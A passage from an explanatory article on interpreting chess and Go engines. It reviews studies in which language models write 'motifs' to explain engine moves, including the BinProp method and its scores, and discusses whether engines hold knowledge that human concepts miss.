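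### Motifs written by language models

Another way to extend the list is to have a language model write new features as short programs, each either true or false for a given position. Press and Golubev (2026) call these features motifs in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They test whether a motif that explains a move still holds as the game continues.

The test starts from 100 positions in master games where the best move gives an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns and a weaker move loses it. Stockfish 18 plays on after both moves. Positions that keep the advantage are "positives", and those that follow the weaker move are "negatives". A language model receives four of each and proposes motifs that should be true of the positives and false of the negatives.

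The researchers then check each motif on eight new positives, eight new negatives and eight "nearby negatives". A nearby negative follows the best move, but the player makes a mistake later and loses the advantage. The motif's score is the lowest of its three accuracies.

The nearby negatives rule out features that fit by coincidence. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the positives from the ordinary negatives, but it is also true of a nearby negative, so it can't be the reason for the advantage.

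Eight language models did poorly when simply asked for motifs. One motif, from Fable 5, checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. It fitted all the examples the model had seen but also matched every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has the language model build a collection of motifs in advance. The method uses 200,000 positions from strong players' games, half good for the player to move and half bad. Over 100 rounds, the model proposes motifs, and a program measures how much more often each is true in the good positions than in the bad ones. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of good positions and 5.5% of bad ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. The program keeps motifs with a gap of more than one percentage point, unless they overlap too much with a better one. To explain a move, BinProp picks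 motifs that have a large gap and fit the example positions.

| Language model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 |
| Average | 0.079 | 0.235 |

BinProp improved every model's score, but every score in the table is still below the average of about 0.35 for a motif that is randomly true or false with equal probability in each position. A motif that is true everywhere scores zero, and real motifs can score lower than random ones because they often have the same value across a whole group of similar positions. The scores are therefore useful for comparing methods, but they don't measure what share of an engine's preference the motifs explain.

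The same problem affects the higher average of 0.660, which Press and Golubev got by using the test answers to pick the best motif from all eight models for each position. They suggest that better selection could improve the results, but picking the best of 24 coin-toss motifs in the same way would give about 0.60.

Two other checks give the method some support. In the first, the researchers drew random sets of ten motifs and fitted a linear surrogate to Stockfish's evaluations with each set. Surrogates fitted with higher-scoring sets, on average, agreed with Stockfish more often about which of two continuations was better, with a correlation of 0.66 between a set's average score and agreement. In the second, 15 titled players compared pairs of explanations and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses. The 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no real preference.

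Using a fixed list of human concepts did little better than asking a language model directly. An earlier system, Concept-Guided Chess Commentary, uses 21 concept probes on Leela's network and gives the five highest-ranked concepts to a language model. It scored 0.051 with Fable 5 as the language model. For one knight move to e4, its explanation mentioned that the knight was centralised, while BinProp's combined material, king safety and attacking pressure.

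BinProp's motifs are still mostly familiar. Material advantage and the bishop pair appear in most of the collections, and the motifs for Go estimate territory or count stones in groups that are short of liberties. Others are more unusual. One from GLM-5.2 counts material only in the centre of the board, and one from Opus 5 is true when a much larger share of the opponent's legal moves risk losing the moving piece.

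A familiar name can also stand for a complicated rule. In Fable 5's collection, 19 of the 20 motifs combine several ideas. One of them, "concrete target", can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king. A large weight on this motif in a surrogate doesn't show which of these matters in a given position.

### How much is missing?

On one reading of the evidence, human concepts cover most of what matters. A probe predicts Stockfish's score well from AlphaZero's activations, and the probe's worst errors had a simple explanation. The new concepts that grandmasters studied also seem to combine ideas they already knew.

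However, the methods favour this conclusion. Probes test only for concepts that somebody has already defined, and language models learn about chess from human writing. Schut and colleagues searched without human labels, but they discarded concepts that failed the teachability filter and then described the rest in human terms. All of these methods would probably miss knowledge that is hard to teach or describe.

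The other interpretation is that strong programs differ from people in the part of their evaluations that named concepts don't capture. Grandmasters already understand mobility and king safety, so these concepts alone can't explain why programs beat them. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of a program's advantage: more computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. The second and third could account for only a small share of the variance in evaluations and still decide games between strong players.

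Even when a program plays well and explains its moves fluently, its explanations may omit information it used to choose them. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to a Leela network and trained it to recommend moves with explanations. Its estimated rating is 2697, close to the grandmaster median of 2730 in fast games on Lichess, and other language models judged its explanations fluent. But the language model has access to the Leela network's activations while it writes, so it could recommend a strong move because of information that never appears in the explanation.

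A more direct test would start from the positions where the evaluations of a surrogate built on human concepts differ most from the network's. Deep searches or complete games from these positions would show which evaluations were more accurate. If the network's usually were, strong players could look for what the positions have in common, as McGrath and colleagues did with the capturable queens. Any feature the players can name should be added to the surrogate's list of concepts. If the network is more accurate but the players can't find a common feature, that would be better evidence of unnamed knowledge than a low $R^2$ or Go shapes that puzzle professionals.
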